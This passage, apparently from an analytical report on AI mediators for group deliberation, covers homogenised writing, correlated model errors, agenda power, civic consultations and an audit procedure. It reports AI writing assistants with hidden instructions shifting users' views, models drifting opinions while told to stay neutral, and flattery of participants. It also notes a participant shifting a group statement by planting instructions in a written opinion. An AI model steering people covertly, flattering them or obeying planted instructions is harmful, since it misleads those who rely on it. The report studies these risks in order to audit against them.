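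Some of the lost detail was substantive. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described the religious background and worship rituals. With AI, they tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which are part of festivals almost anywhere. If people use autocomplete to write their private opinions for a tool like the Habermas Machine, some of the differences between their views could be lost before the AI mediator processes them.

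More uniform writing doesn't always mean more uniform views. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI use made writing simpler and more alike but left the core content the same. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, most studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. Such comparisons are weak evidence about how AI affects the writing of people who use it to help express opinions they already have.

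### Evidence that the problem is smaller than it looks

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the work by Jiang and colleagues and found that it had not established its main claim. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Two answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still had a similarity above 0.8.

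Some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison. The original answers passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 percent of the answers compared it to a river, though time drew some of the least diverse answers of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also say "river" most of the time, so it is still unclear how much more repetitive the models are.

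Spiro looked for narrowing in actual forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict events. Spiro first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

Spiro's figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. If two forecasters both give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors will match perfectly, although neither has made a mistake. The figure includes this kind of overlap. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people comes from a different study, and a fair comparison would measure people and models on the same questions in the same way.

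Spiro then followed 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they were also becoming more accurate as more information came in. After accounting for this, Spiro found no significant movement towards the models' predictions. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also used the first forecast after 1 February 2023, just two months after the launch, so it can't show much about a period when far more people rely on AI.

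AI can also widen the range of views. A bot that added missing arguments broadened the online discussions about AI in healthcare, and Córdova and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI prompts increased the range of topics in group brainstorming. These results are compatible with the writing experiments because a system that looks for missing arguments works differently from autocomplete, which suggests what a person is most likely to say next.

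### Collecting private opinions first

One way to protect diversity of views is to have people write down their own before they see anyone else's, including the AI's. The Habermas Machine already does this. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on more than 41,000 recorded judgements, including skin cancer diagnoses and attempts to spot deepfakes.

Usually, an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Another method is for a person and an AI to judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues estimated that judging separately was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

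People tended to reject advice that contradicted their own view. When the AI was right and the person disagreed, the person switched only 34 percent of the time, while a tiebreaker agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time. But tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received advice. Using a tiebreaker was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. With a less accurate AI, it could do worse than giving advice.

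The result also isn't purely a benefit of independence, because the method brings in a second person whenever there is a disagreement. This happened in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison would be fairer if people who received advice got the same extra help. Berger and colleagues also built the teams from recorded answers, so nobody had to deal with a colleague who overruled them.

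Private opinions help only if they are independent. If everyone asks the same chatbot what to think before writing to the mediator, their errors may be correlated. A non-directive chatbot like the one Li and colleagues used should reduce this risk.

### Using several different models

Consulting several models should also help, but probably less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

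Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms used randomly chosen models to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the gap is reasonable, because every firm should reject an unsuitable applicant, but an applicant whom one model misjudged would also have been less likely to get an interview elsewhere.

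Rival governments may not get independent advice even if each uses a model from its own country. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81. Both models are now old, and the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues applies to this figure too. Still, if an American and a Chinese model both rated a safety test as reliable, this would be weaker confirmation than it appeared.

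Using different models can still help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that deliberation improved accuracy among different models but not among copies of the same model. Giving each AI different evidence also reduced herding. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people usually became more accurate after consulting three AI advisers, whether or not the advisers agreed.

Including people may add more diversity than including another model. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), averaging raised the accuracy of human answers from 0.55 to 0.611, but that of model answers only from 0.61 to 0.652, because the models' errors were more alike. An easier option is to ask one model for more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased measured diversity, though more varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

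### Reporting dissent beside the group statement

A mediator could also report the disagreement that remains. For example, it might write that six of eight members support a 90-day pause, one would accept 60 days, and one objects because inspectors could copy trade secrets. This is much more useful than saying that members broadly support a pause, and it would make rare views harder to leave out of a summary.

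Direct evidence for this remedy is lacking, but one part of the experiment by Lee and colleagues tested something similar. In some groups, the junior could privately send a dissenting view to the AI, which rephrased it and posted it as its own. The AI also posted its own counterarguments, so that the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from the junior.

This backfired. On a seven-point scale, juniors' sense that they could safely speak up averaged 3.17 with this system and 4.25 without AI. Their overall satisfaction also fell, from 3.79 to 2.92. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and some juniors felt worse after seeing the group dismiss their views. Only about a dozen juniors used this version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it is plausible that people take an objection more seriously if they know that another person actually holds it.

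A written report could give the number of people who object without naming them. But Lee and colleagues point out that this offers little protection in a small group, because an unusual opinion can reveal who holds it. If four AI companies were negotiating a pause and the report mentioned one objection about inspectors, the other three could probably guess who had made it. The mediator could instead ask everyone to rank several options, including a change that would satisfy the objector, such as inspections on the company's own computers.

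## Testing whether the assistant steers the outcome

When members rank several options, whoever writes the options has power over the result. Suppose five AI companies are considering two draft agreements. Draft A is a 60-day pause with outside inspectors, and draft B is a 90-day pause in which each company reports on itself.

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 | Company 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
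| Would approve A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would approve B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Either draft would pass by four votes to one, so the mediator can choose between outside inspectors (A) and self-reporting (B) by putting only one draft to the vote, without overriding anyone. If two of the three companies that would accept either draft prefer B, then B would beat A by 3 to 2 in a direct contest. The mediator could still show only A and get 80 percent approval for an agreement that most of the companies like less than B.

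Political scientists call this agenda power, and measures of endorsement can't detect it. Habermas Machine participants see only a few of the candidate statements it writes. The Schulze method can be a sensible way to choose among the candidates, but it can't select a statement the model never wrote. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 version blocked exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the candidates varied. They would like the set to reflect the participants' views in proportion.

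### Mistakes about what people want

A mediator that predicts votes, as the Habermas Machine does, can favour people whose votes it predicts best. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes an EU-funded project in which language models predicted policy choices more accurately for participants who were liberal, college-educated or younger.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern with AI stand-ins for Swiss lawmakers. The stand-ins used each lawmaker's record up to 2023 to rate party press releases on later issues. For the Social Democrats, the stand-ins' ratings correlated at 0.68 with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches about those issues. For the right-wing Swiss People's Party, the correlation was only 0.22. A language model produced both sets of ratings, so the correlations measure consistency more than accuracy. Conservative lawmakers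 may also hold more varied views, which would make them harder to predict.

Summaries can go wrong in a similar way. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 3,000 Americans wrote opinions on ten questions and 18 models summarised them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions and varied with the order in which the model read the opinions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that people who spoke in the middle of European Parliament debates got too little coverage when a model summarised the whole debate at once. Summarising in stages reduced this problem but exposed differences between parties that the order effect had hidden.

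All of this can happen without anyone intending it, but an organiser who knew about the order effect could deliberately put a proposal's opponents in the middle of the file.

### Members who game the mediator

The rule that combines people's preferences determines how much they can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five members score two drafts from 1 to 7. Three give X a 6 and Y a 5, while the other two give X a 4 and Y a 5. X wins on average score, 5.2 to 5. But if one of the two exaggerates and gives X a 1 and Y a 7, Y wins, 5.4 to 4.6. If members rank the drafts instead, X wins 3 to 2 whether or not that member exaggerates.

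Rankings don't prevent every kind of lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from rankings when at least three options could win. Any such rule will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences, unless it lets one person decide.

Participants can also manipulate a mediator that reads free text. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* found that a single participant can shift the group statement by planting instructions for the model in a written opinion, though defences substantially reduce the problem.

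The assistant can also distort the result by flattering the members. If it privately tells each person that their position is reasonable, they may all become less willing to compromise. In a shared chat, it might favour whoever speaks first by agreeing with them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that good deliberation may be at odds with people's preference for validation and avoiding conflict, and recommends evaluating the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction. It is unclear how much flattery changes what groups decide.

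### Systems told to persuade

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from systems instructed to persuade. It shows what a dishonest operator could do, but not how much a mediator with neutral instructions would steer the outcome.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3 writing assistant with a hidden instruction to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good. In a later survey, 45 percent of them said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote without an assistant.

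Few participants noticed the slant. Only 30 percent of those who disagreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 10 percent of those who agreed with it. Convenience explains part of the effect on the posts, because people who wrote quickly were influenced more, but the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing.

GPT-3 is obsolete, but an operator could add a hidden instruction to a mediator just as easily today. Telling users about the risk may not help much. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, in which warning participants about the bias before or after the task did not reduce its influence. Suggestions from the assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as plain text, so part of the effect seems to come from people writing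 the biased view themselves.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of deliberate persuasion. The researchers had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

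The operator's choices mattered more than the size of the model. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size, released seven months apart, differed by about three points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

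Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The Habermas Machine uses nearly the same method to find statements that people will endorse. An operator who wanted to push a conclusion could use the same technology with different training data.

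Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The models don't seem to have persuaded people by lying, because telling one to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

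These participants were alone with the AI. In a group discussion, other members could challenge a false claim, so the effect on a group's decision might be smaller.

### Drift in systems told to stay neutral

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from five families. They asked the models to improve real social media posts about subjects such as abortion, feminism and climate change while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Software scored each post's stance before and after the edit, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

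The models changed the opinions anyway. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable towards every topic except atheism, and models from other companies mostly shifted posts in the same direction. The main analysis included only edits that stayed on the author's side of the issue, so an author could easily approve these changes without noticing them.

A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict this drift. The models expressed positive views of atheism but tended to make posts about it less favourable. Across all models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and drift was only 0.41.

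Small shifts can also add up when people respond to each other's edited opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which each person keeps a weight λ on their original opinion and gives the rest to other people's opinions, as the AI presents them. The AI keeps a share m of each opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion ν. In the simplest case, where everyone is equally stubborn and gives as much influence as they receive, the average opinion x settles where

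x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)(mx + (1 − m)ν)

Suppose the average opinion at the start, x₀, is 0.5, ν is 0.8, λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9. A single edit moves the average by 0.03, to 0.53, but after people have influenced each other it settles at about 0.557, nearly twice the initial shift. In simulations on a real network of Twitter connections, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. But the people were simulated, and a mediator that revises its draft once gives a bias much less opportunity to build up.

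Facilitators can shift the decisions of real groups too. In the charity experiment, facilitators told to stay neutral changed one charity's share by up to 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues also found larger shifts for charities whose shares varied more across unassisted groups. Steering may therefore be strongest when people have not settled on a view, which is often why they want a mediator.

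### An audit that a sponsor could run

Tsirtsis and colleagues also showed how to trace a bias to its source. On X, the platform's AI model, Grok, can explain a post to readers. The team ran this feature on 39 posts that favoured abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, and collected 1,170 claims from the explanations. When a post favoured abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of the claims supported the post and only 4 percent opposed it.

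X had published its instructions to Grok, so the team could remove the four guidelines in them one at a time. The bias came mainly from a guideline to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

A city council or foundation that pays for a mediator could run a similar audit before relying on the results.

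1. Publish the instructions, and choose the measures in advance. Li and colleagues published theirs, which forbid the reflection chatbot to try to make a participant's stance less extreme. Outsiders can check transcripts against rules like these.
2. Randomly assign groups to different models, and some groups to no assistant. Comparing the models reveals leanings that they don't share. The groups without an assistant are necessary to reveal leanings that the models do share.
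3. Give the mediator the same opinions several times, with the authors' identities swapped and the order shuffled. Changing names is not enough, because *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that models can infer identity from the way people write. Testers should also express the same argument in different dialects and with different levels of formality.
4. Record where each decision ends up, separately from how satisfied people are. Report the shifts issue by issue, since opposite shifts can cancel out in an average.
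5. Ask some testers to exaggerate or hide their preferences, and measure how much they gain.
6. Keep a log of every candidate statement, predicted ranking and vote, so that outsiders can repeat the count and see which drafts the members never saw. Tessler and colleagues suggest also showing members the predictions about them during the session and letting them make corrections.

The second step needs many groups. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of δ points at the usual 5 percent significance level, each condition needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² groups, where σ is the standard deviation of results across groups. If σ is 15 points, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 144 groups per condition. Two models and a condition without AI would require 432 groups, or 2,160 people in groups of five. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many. Few city councils could afford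 this alone, but several could share the cost of one audit of the same system.

People should do at least some of the scoring. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the best general-purpose model's ratings of summaries correlated at only about 0.20 with human ratings. A much smaller model trained on human ratings reached 0.48.

When groups with an assistant reach different outcomes from groups without one, the difference isn't always harmful. In the hiring task, the GPT-5 facilitator moved groups towards the best candidate, which was the purpose of the exercise. If there is no correct answer, auditors have to read the transcripts and judge whether members changed their minds because of each other's arguments or because the assistant kept repeating one proposal.

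Sponsors should also repeat the audit after each major update, because a developer can make a model considerably more persuasive without making it larger, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

A negotiation between AI developers would be much harder to audit, because it would happen once and involve only a few people. Auditors could rehearse it with stand-ins, but the stand-ins would have less at stake and less reason to lie. The developers would also want to keep the logs secret, so they would need an auditor they all trusted.

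### How well people can protect themselves

One defense of AI mediation is that human mediators also steer outcomes. People who chair meetings, for example, choose what to put to a vote. The charity experiment had no human facilitators, so it can't show whether a person would have shifted the money less than the AI did.

AI does have an advantage when it tries to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice, but the AI still changed people's views by 4.6 points more. Most of its advantage seems to come from how much it can write. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the team limited the AI to human length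 and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A sponsor could therefore reduce the risk by limiting the length and frequency of a facilitator's messages.

But the comparison with human mediators is misleading when the same model serves many groups. Suppose 100 human mediators each push their group's result by 5 points, in random directions. Their pushes mostly cancel out, so the average result typically moves by about half a point. If one AI model pushes all 100 groups by 2 points in the same direction, the average moves by the full 2 points.

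As a second defence, members can reject a draft they dislike. This protects them from a terrible agreement, but not from agenda power. In the five-company example, four companies prefer draft A to no agreement, so they would accept it even if most of them preferred B. Members have more control if they can see several drafts and add their own.

The option to reject a draft also protects people only if they notice that something is wrong, and this protection is weakest when they trust the process more while it is steering them. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money. Participants in the 2024 trials also saw the Habermas Machine's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. In Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that people who see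 an AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically. High approval and trust are therefore not evidence that a mediator isn't steering the outcome.

Competing mediators, or one that the parties choose together, could spread the power. This works best if the models lean in different directions, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies often lean the same way. Someone also has to decide which mediator's draft goes to a vote, so someone would still hold agenda power. And if the parties choose a mediator by how much they enjoyed using it, they may reward flattery. On that basis, participants in the charity experiment would probably have rejected Claude Haiku, the least talkative facilitator.

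Rival developers or governments could choose AI mediators by their audit results. Each side could nominate one, and both sides could rank all the agreements the mediators draft, with "no agreement" as an option. Neither side would then control the agenda, but a bias shared by both models could still affect every draft.

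## Putting the tools to work in public decisions and diplomacy

Governments have so far used cooperation tools mainly to consult their own citizens. AI usually sorts the comments or helps run the discussion, and officials then decide what to do with the results. California has published a fairly complete account of one such consultation, on how to rebuild after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025.

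### From question to decision in Los Angeles

The state chose the topic and opened the consultation on 24 February 2025 through Engaged California, a programme run by its Office of Data and Innovation. According to the wildfire edition of Engaged California's *What we heard*, more than 900 people affected by the fires took part as unpaid volunteers.

Residents first wrote about their concerns. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports that a group of policy experts, disaster specialists and community leaders then used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options. The state office also shared the main categories with elected officials, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Fire survivors shaping LA fire rebuilding action plan*. Finally, residents discussed and voted on the options on an anonymous, moderated website.

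Whoever reduced the comments to 19 options held most of the power over the agenda. Residents cast only 3,977 votes, an average of about 209 per option, and the five most popular options became the action plan. Burying power lines came first, with average support of 92 percent. Such high support is not surprising, because burying power lines is very expensive and the published descriptions of the five winners list benefits but no costs. Weinberg (2025) similarly argues in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* that short written exchanges generally can't resolve the trade-offs in high-stakes decisions. Weinberg helped design the programme and otherwise praises it.

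It is hard to tell how much the consultation changed. The state lists many official responses, including $3 billion in federal assistance and loans, faster permits and a review of emergency alerts. But officials had good reasons to do most of this after a disaster anyway, and the governor signed the order to speed up burying power lines in March 2025, before residents had voted on it. The clearest sign of influence is that the county's recovery fund now includes rental assistance, which the state presents as a response to renters who asked officials not to leave them out.

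Weinberg recommends giving participants "receipts" that link what they said to what officials did, along with an independent evaluation. An evaluator could ask officials to write down their plans before a consultation and compare those plans with what they did afterwards.

### Checking how AI sorts the comments

California's second consultation asked state employees how to make government more efficient. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

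The office received 2,477 comments from 1,469 employees and planned to have a language model extract each proposed solution, then count which were most common. This failed because people wrote long answers with several ideas, a lot of context and the internal names of their own systems. The office sorted the comments by theme instead of ranking the solutions.

Researchers read a random sample of the comments and settled on 10 themes and 65 subthemes. The model then labelled the remaining comments. Engineers compared its labels with the researchers' and looked for themes it used too often. When the model couldn't identify a comment's topic, it sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes. The team wrote clearer definitions to reduce these errors and labelled the last difficult cases by hand. It also kept every version of its prompts so others could audit the work.

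This is a sensible procedure, and abandoning the ranking was probably the best decision in it. A list of the "top ten solutions" would have depended heavily on how the model happened to split and match the comments, even though it would have looked more useful to a minister. The checks were internal, though, since the office that ran the consultation also chose the categories and judged the labels.

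### A county plans for 2050

Bowling Green, Kentucky, had a much larger turnout. In early 2025 the surrounding Warren County asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports that nearly 8,000 people contributed about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes through Polis, the voting tool that maps where groups agree. Those participants were about 5 percent of the county's population. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* quotes Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, telling an interviewer that an ordinary town hall on these subjects draws 23 people.

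According to PBS News Hour, Gorman had already brought together about 100 local leaders to plan for growth when Google's technology incubator, Jigsaw, got in touch. Jigsaw's AI tool, Sensemaker, turned the residents' input into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

Eight groups of volunteers then combined the report with their own ideas, and a consulting firm merged their recommendations into nine priorities with guidance from a steering committee. In April 2026 the initiative presented these as recommendations to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body.

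At least one popular idea, redeveloping the riverfront, made it into the 2026 plan. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* quotes Gorman as saying that it had over 80 percent positive feedback, though local leaders may well have wanted it anyway. Other priorities, such as telling the area's story with "oneness", are so general that almost nobody could object. Low and colleagues found the same weakness in AI-written consensus statements. The plan proposes reviewing progress in five-year cycles with measurable milestones, so by 2031 it should be clear which recommendations the county acted on.

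### Taiwan's route from discussion to law

The strongest claim that such a process changed the law comes from Taiwan. Volunteers and officials set up vTaiwan, an online consultation process, in the mid-2010s and used Polis to look for common ground on subjects such as how to regulate Uber. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, says in a transcript published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs that vTaiwan "passed half a dozen laws, and regulations". This overstates its role, since vTaiwan could only make recommendations to the ministries and legislature that made the rules.

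In 2024, while Tang was still minister, the government convened an assembly on scam advertisements that used deepfakes of famous people. In remarks archived on SayIt, a public collection of transcripts, Tang describes sending text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and choosing 447 volunteers who statistically matched the population. They met in groups of ten. AI only facilitated the discussions, and people had to convince the other nine in their group before an idea could go further. One proposal was to label every advertisement as a probable scam unless the person shown endorsing it had digitally signed it. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to disclose who is behind an advertisement.

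The details come mostly from Tang, who doesn't always give the same figures. In SayIt's *2025-08-21 Interview with Indo-Pacific journalists* (2025), they are 100,000 messages and 450 people. The difference hardly matters for the result, but this is an organiser's account and not an evaluation.

Even so, Taiwan's case differs from the American ones because the ministry that convened the assembly was responsible for the subject and could help turn its proposals into a bill. Most of the public was also on the same side, since few voters want more scam advertisements. The platforms that sold the advertisements had something to lose, but their agreement was not required.

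### Agreement that takes effect automatically

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, users write notes that add context to a post, and other users rate them. If a note gets enough support from people who usually disagree, X displays it under the post without an official having to approve it. Since 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, but people still rate them.

The basic model predicts each rating as

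rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term is the rater's position, fᵤ, multiplied by the note's slant, fₙ. The software estimates raters' positions from their past ratings, so they don't have to state their politics. A note's score is iₙ, which leaves out any support that the slant can explain.

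Suppose 90 raters are on one side (position +1) and 10 are on the other (position −1), and all are equally inclined to rate notes helpful. If 90 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one find a note helpful, its overall approval is 82 percent. But the model fits these ratings as 0.5 + 0.4 × position, and only the 0.5 counts towards the note's score. A note that 65 percent of each group find helpful has no slant, so it scores 0.65 and ranks higher.

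Community Notes deals with one of the main problems in the consultations, because agreement among raters leads directly to action. The action is small, since a note only adds a few lines of text to a post, but the post's author can't block it. Most proposed notes never score high enough to appear, and X can change the scoring formula. A similar rule for AI development, such as an automatic pause whenever enough raters from both countries consider a model dangerous, would need governments and companies to give up their veto in advance.

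### Peace talks and diplomacy

The documented uses of AI in peace processes are much more limited. In June 2020 the office of the United Nations envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis online, using software that groups and compares written answers as they arrive. The UN later ran similar dialogues in Libya. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to…?* (2026) reports that the Dutch company Dembrane has supported peacebuilding initiatives in Northern Ireland. Dembrane's software transcribes small-group conversations and identifies themes, which participants can correct while they are still in the room. The article gives no figures or results for the Northern Irish work.

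All of these were consultations that may have helped mediators understand what the public would accept, but the AI did not propose terms to the warring parties. Researchers have also used language models to simulate negotiations, which involves even less risk because nobody is bound by the deal. An AI mediator between rival governments would be a much bigger step, because each government would have to enter its real limits into software it might not control, and a leak could weaken its position for years.

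### Why good processes often change nothing

Deliberative democracy had this problem long before AI. In *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, an article for the National Civic League, Leighninger (2026) looks back over more than three decades and finds that technically excellent processes often have no effect on policy, while more modest ones sometimes do.

The most consistent difference is whether officials committed beforehand, for example to vote on the recommendations or respond by a set date. Such commitments don't guarantee anything, and some processes without them have still shifted debates. But officials usually see the results before deciding whether to take them seriously, which makes unwelcome results easy to ignore.

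California enacted a law on the Engaged California programme in September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2103*, 2026). According to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version, the bill barred funders from choosing topics and required a yearly report on follow-up. The reporting requirement would make it more embarrassing to ignore people, but it is much weaker than requiring a vote.

Turnout also matters. Better software lets governments read far more comments than before, but people still have to write them. More than 247,000 state employees were invited to California's second consultation, according to Marino and Weinberg (2026), but only about 0.6 percent took part. Those who respond may also be atypical of the people a decision affects, and Consultation Guru points out that reading their comments more accurately doesn't change that.

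Choosing participants by lottery can make a small group representative, as in Taiwan, where a few hundred people could stand in for millions. But Leighninger argues that representativeness isn't enough, because politicians answer to everyone who can vote and need to see that many other people are following the process and care about the result. One of the better examples is Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and reports to voters. Voters who merely knew about the panels' work felt differently about their own political influence.

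Distrust among participants or officials can undermine a process. Participants who never hear what happened to their ideas have little reason to come back, and officials may suspect that the comments did not come from people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a California bill specifying that an AI system is not a "member of the public" under open-meeting and public-records laws. Without such a rule, an organised campaign could use AI agents to fill a consultation with comments from invented residents, and a tool like Sensemaker would summarise them along with everyone else's.

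Timing is another common problem. Citizens can deliberate in a few days after some months of preparation, but governments may take years to decide. Leighninger notes that the political will may have faded by then. This is especially a problem for AI, because the models an assembly makes recommendations about could be obsolete by the time a legislature votes.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

California has already consulted the public on AI itself. The state is home to 33 of the top 50 AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026). The AI edition of Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people gave their views through surveys and live discussions.

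Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes: holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Slower development was not among them. The governor's office says the results will "help guide" policy, and lists them alongside laws such as SB 53, which was in force before the consultation began. The report came out only in October 2026, so it is too soon to expect much more.

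Tang, who has also advised Engaged California, does not want a general slowdown either. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang says translation is known to be safe and should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for systems that people understand less well than rockets should go to safer uses. Tang also wants checks on AI to be open enough for outsiders to verify. On this view, the public has to decide which kinds of AI to build, which is a better question for an assembly than whether to go faster or slower. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang by arguing that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge different proposals, while an assembly has time to consider the details.

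Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerous AI. Independence would make the assembly harder to capture, but Leighninger's experience suggests that policymakers could also ignore it more easily, because processes entirely outside policymaking are the most likely to have no effect. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, is trying to attach assemblies to talks that governments already hold. That seems more promising, although those talks would also have to be able to produce binding commitments.

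### What nobody has tested

The public consultations had higher stakes than the laboratory trials, but most participants still spoke only for themselves and could not commit anyone else to a deal.

A company or trade union behaves differently. Its negotiators answer to shareholders or members, who may reject a compromise the negotiators privately consider fair. The organization can hire people to study the mediator and find out which wording gets the best result. If it dislikes the outcome, it can lobby the legislature, go to court or leave. Consultation Guru has doubts about using these tools for hard decisions, partly because those decisions need to involve people with very specific interests.

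The Uber consultation in Taiwan comes closest, because taxi drivers and Uber both had income at stake. But it predates today's language models, and the government could impose rules whether or not the two sides agreed. Rival AI powers have no government above them that could do the same.

Researchers could run an intermediate test, such as offering an AI mediator to a random half of a few hundred wage negotiations between employers and unions. They could then compare how many negotiations in each group reached a deal without a strike, and how many of the deals both sides were still keeping a year later. Water disputes between farming districts would also work. These parties know each other, have secrets to protect and will meet again, so success would be much more relevant to AI developers than success in another trial with strangers.

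## Working out when better communication would stop a race

An AI mediator that worked well in wage talks could still fail between AI developers. It could help if each developer wanted to slow down but doubted that the others would. If each preferred to race even when certain that the others had stopped, a mediator couldn't help much.

### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what each choice is worth to the developer making it.

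| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Racing alone might be worth only 3 if the developer worries that going fast will cause an accident. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the advantage of being far ahead outweighs the added risk, racing alone might be worth 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. In both games, holding back is worth 4p on average. In the assurance game, racing is worth

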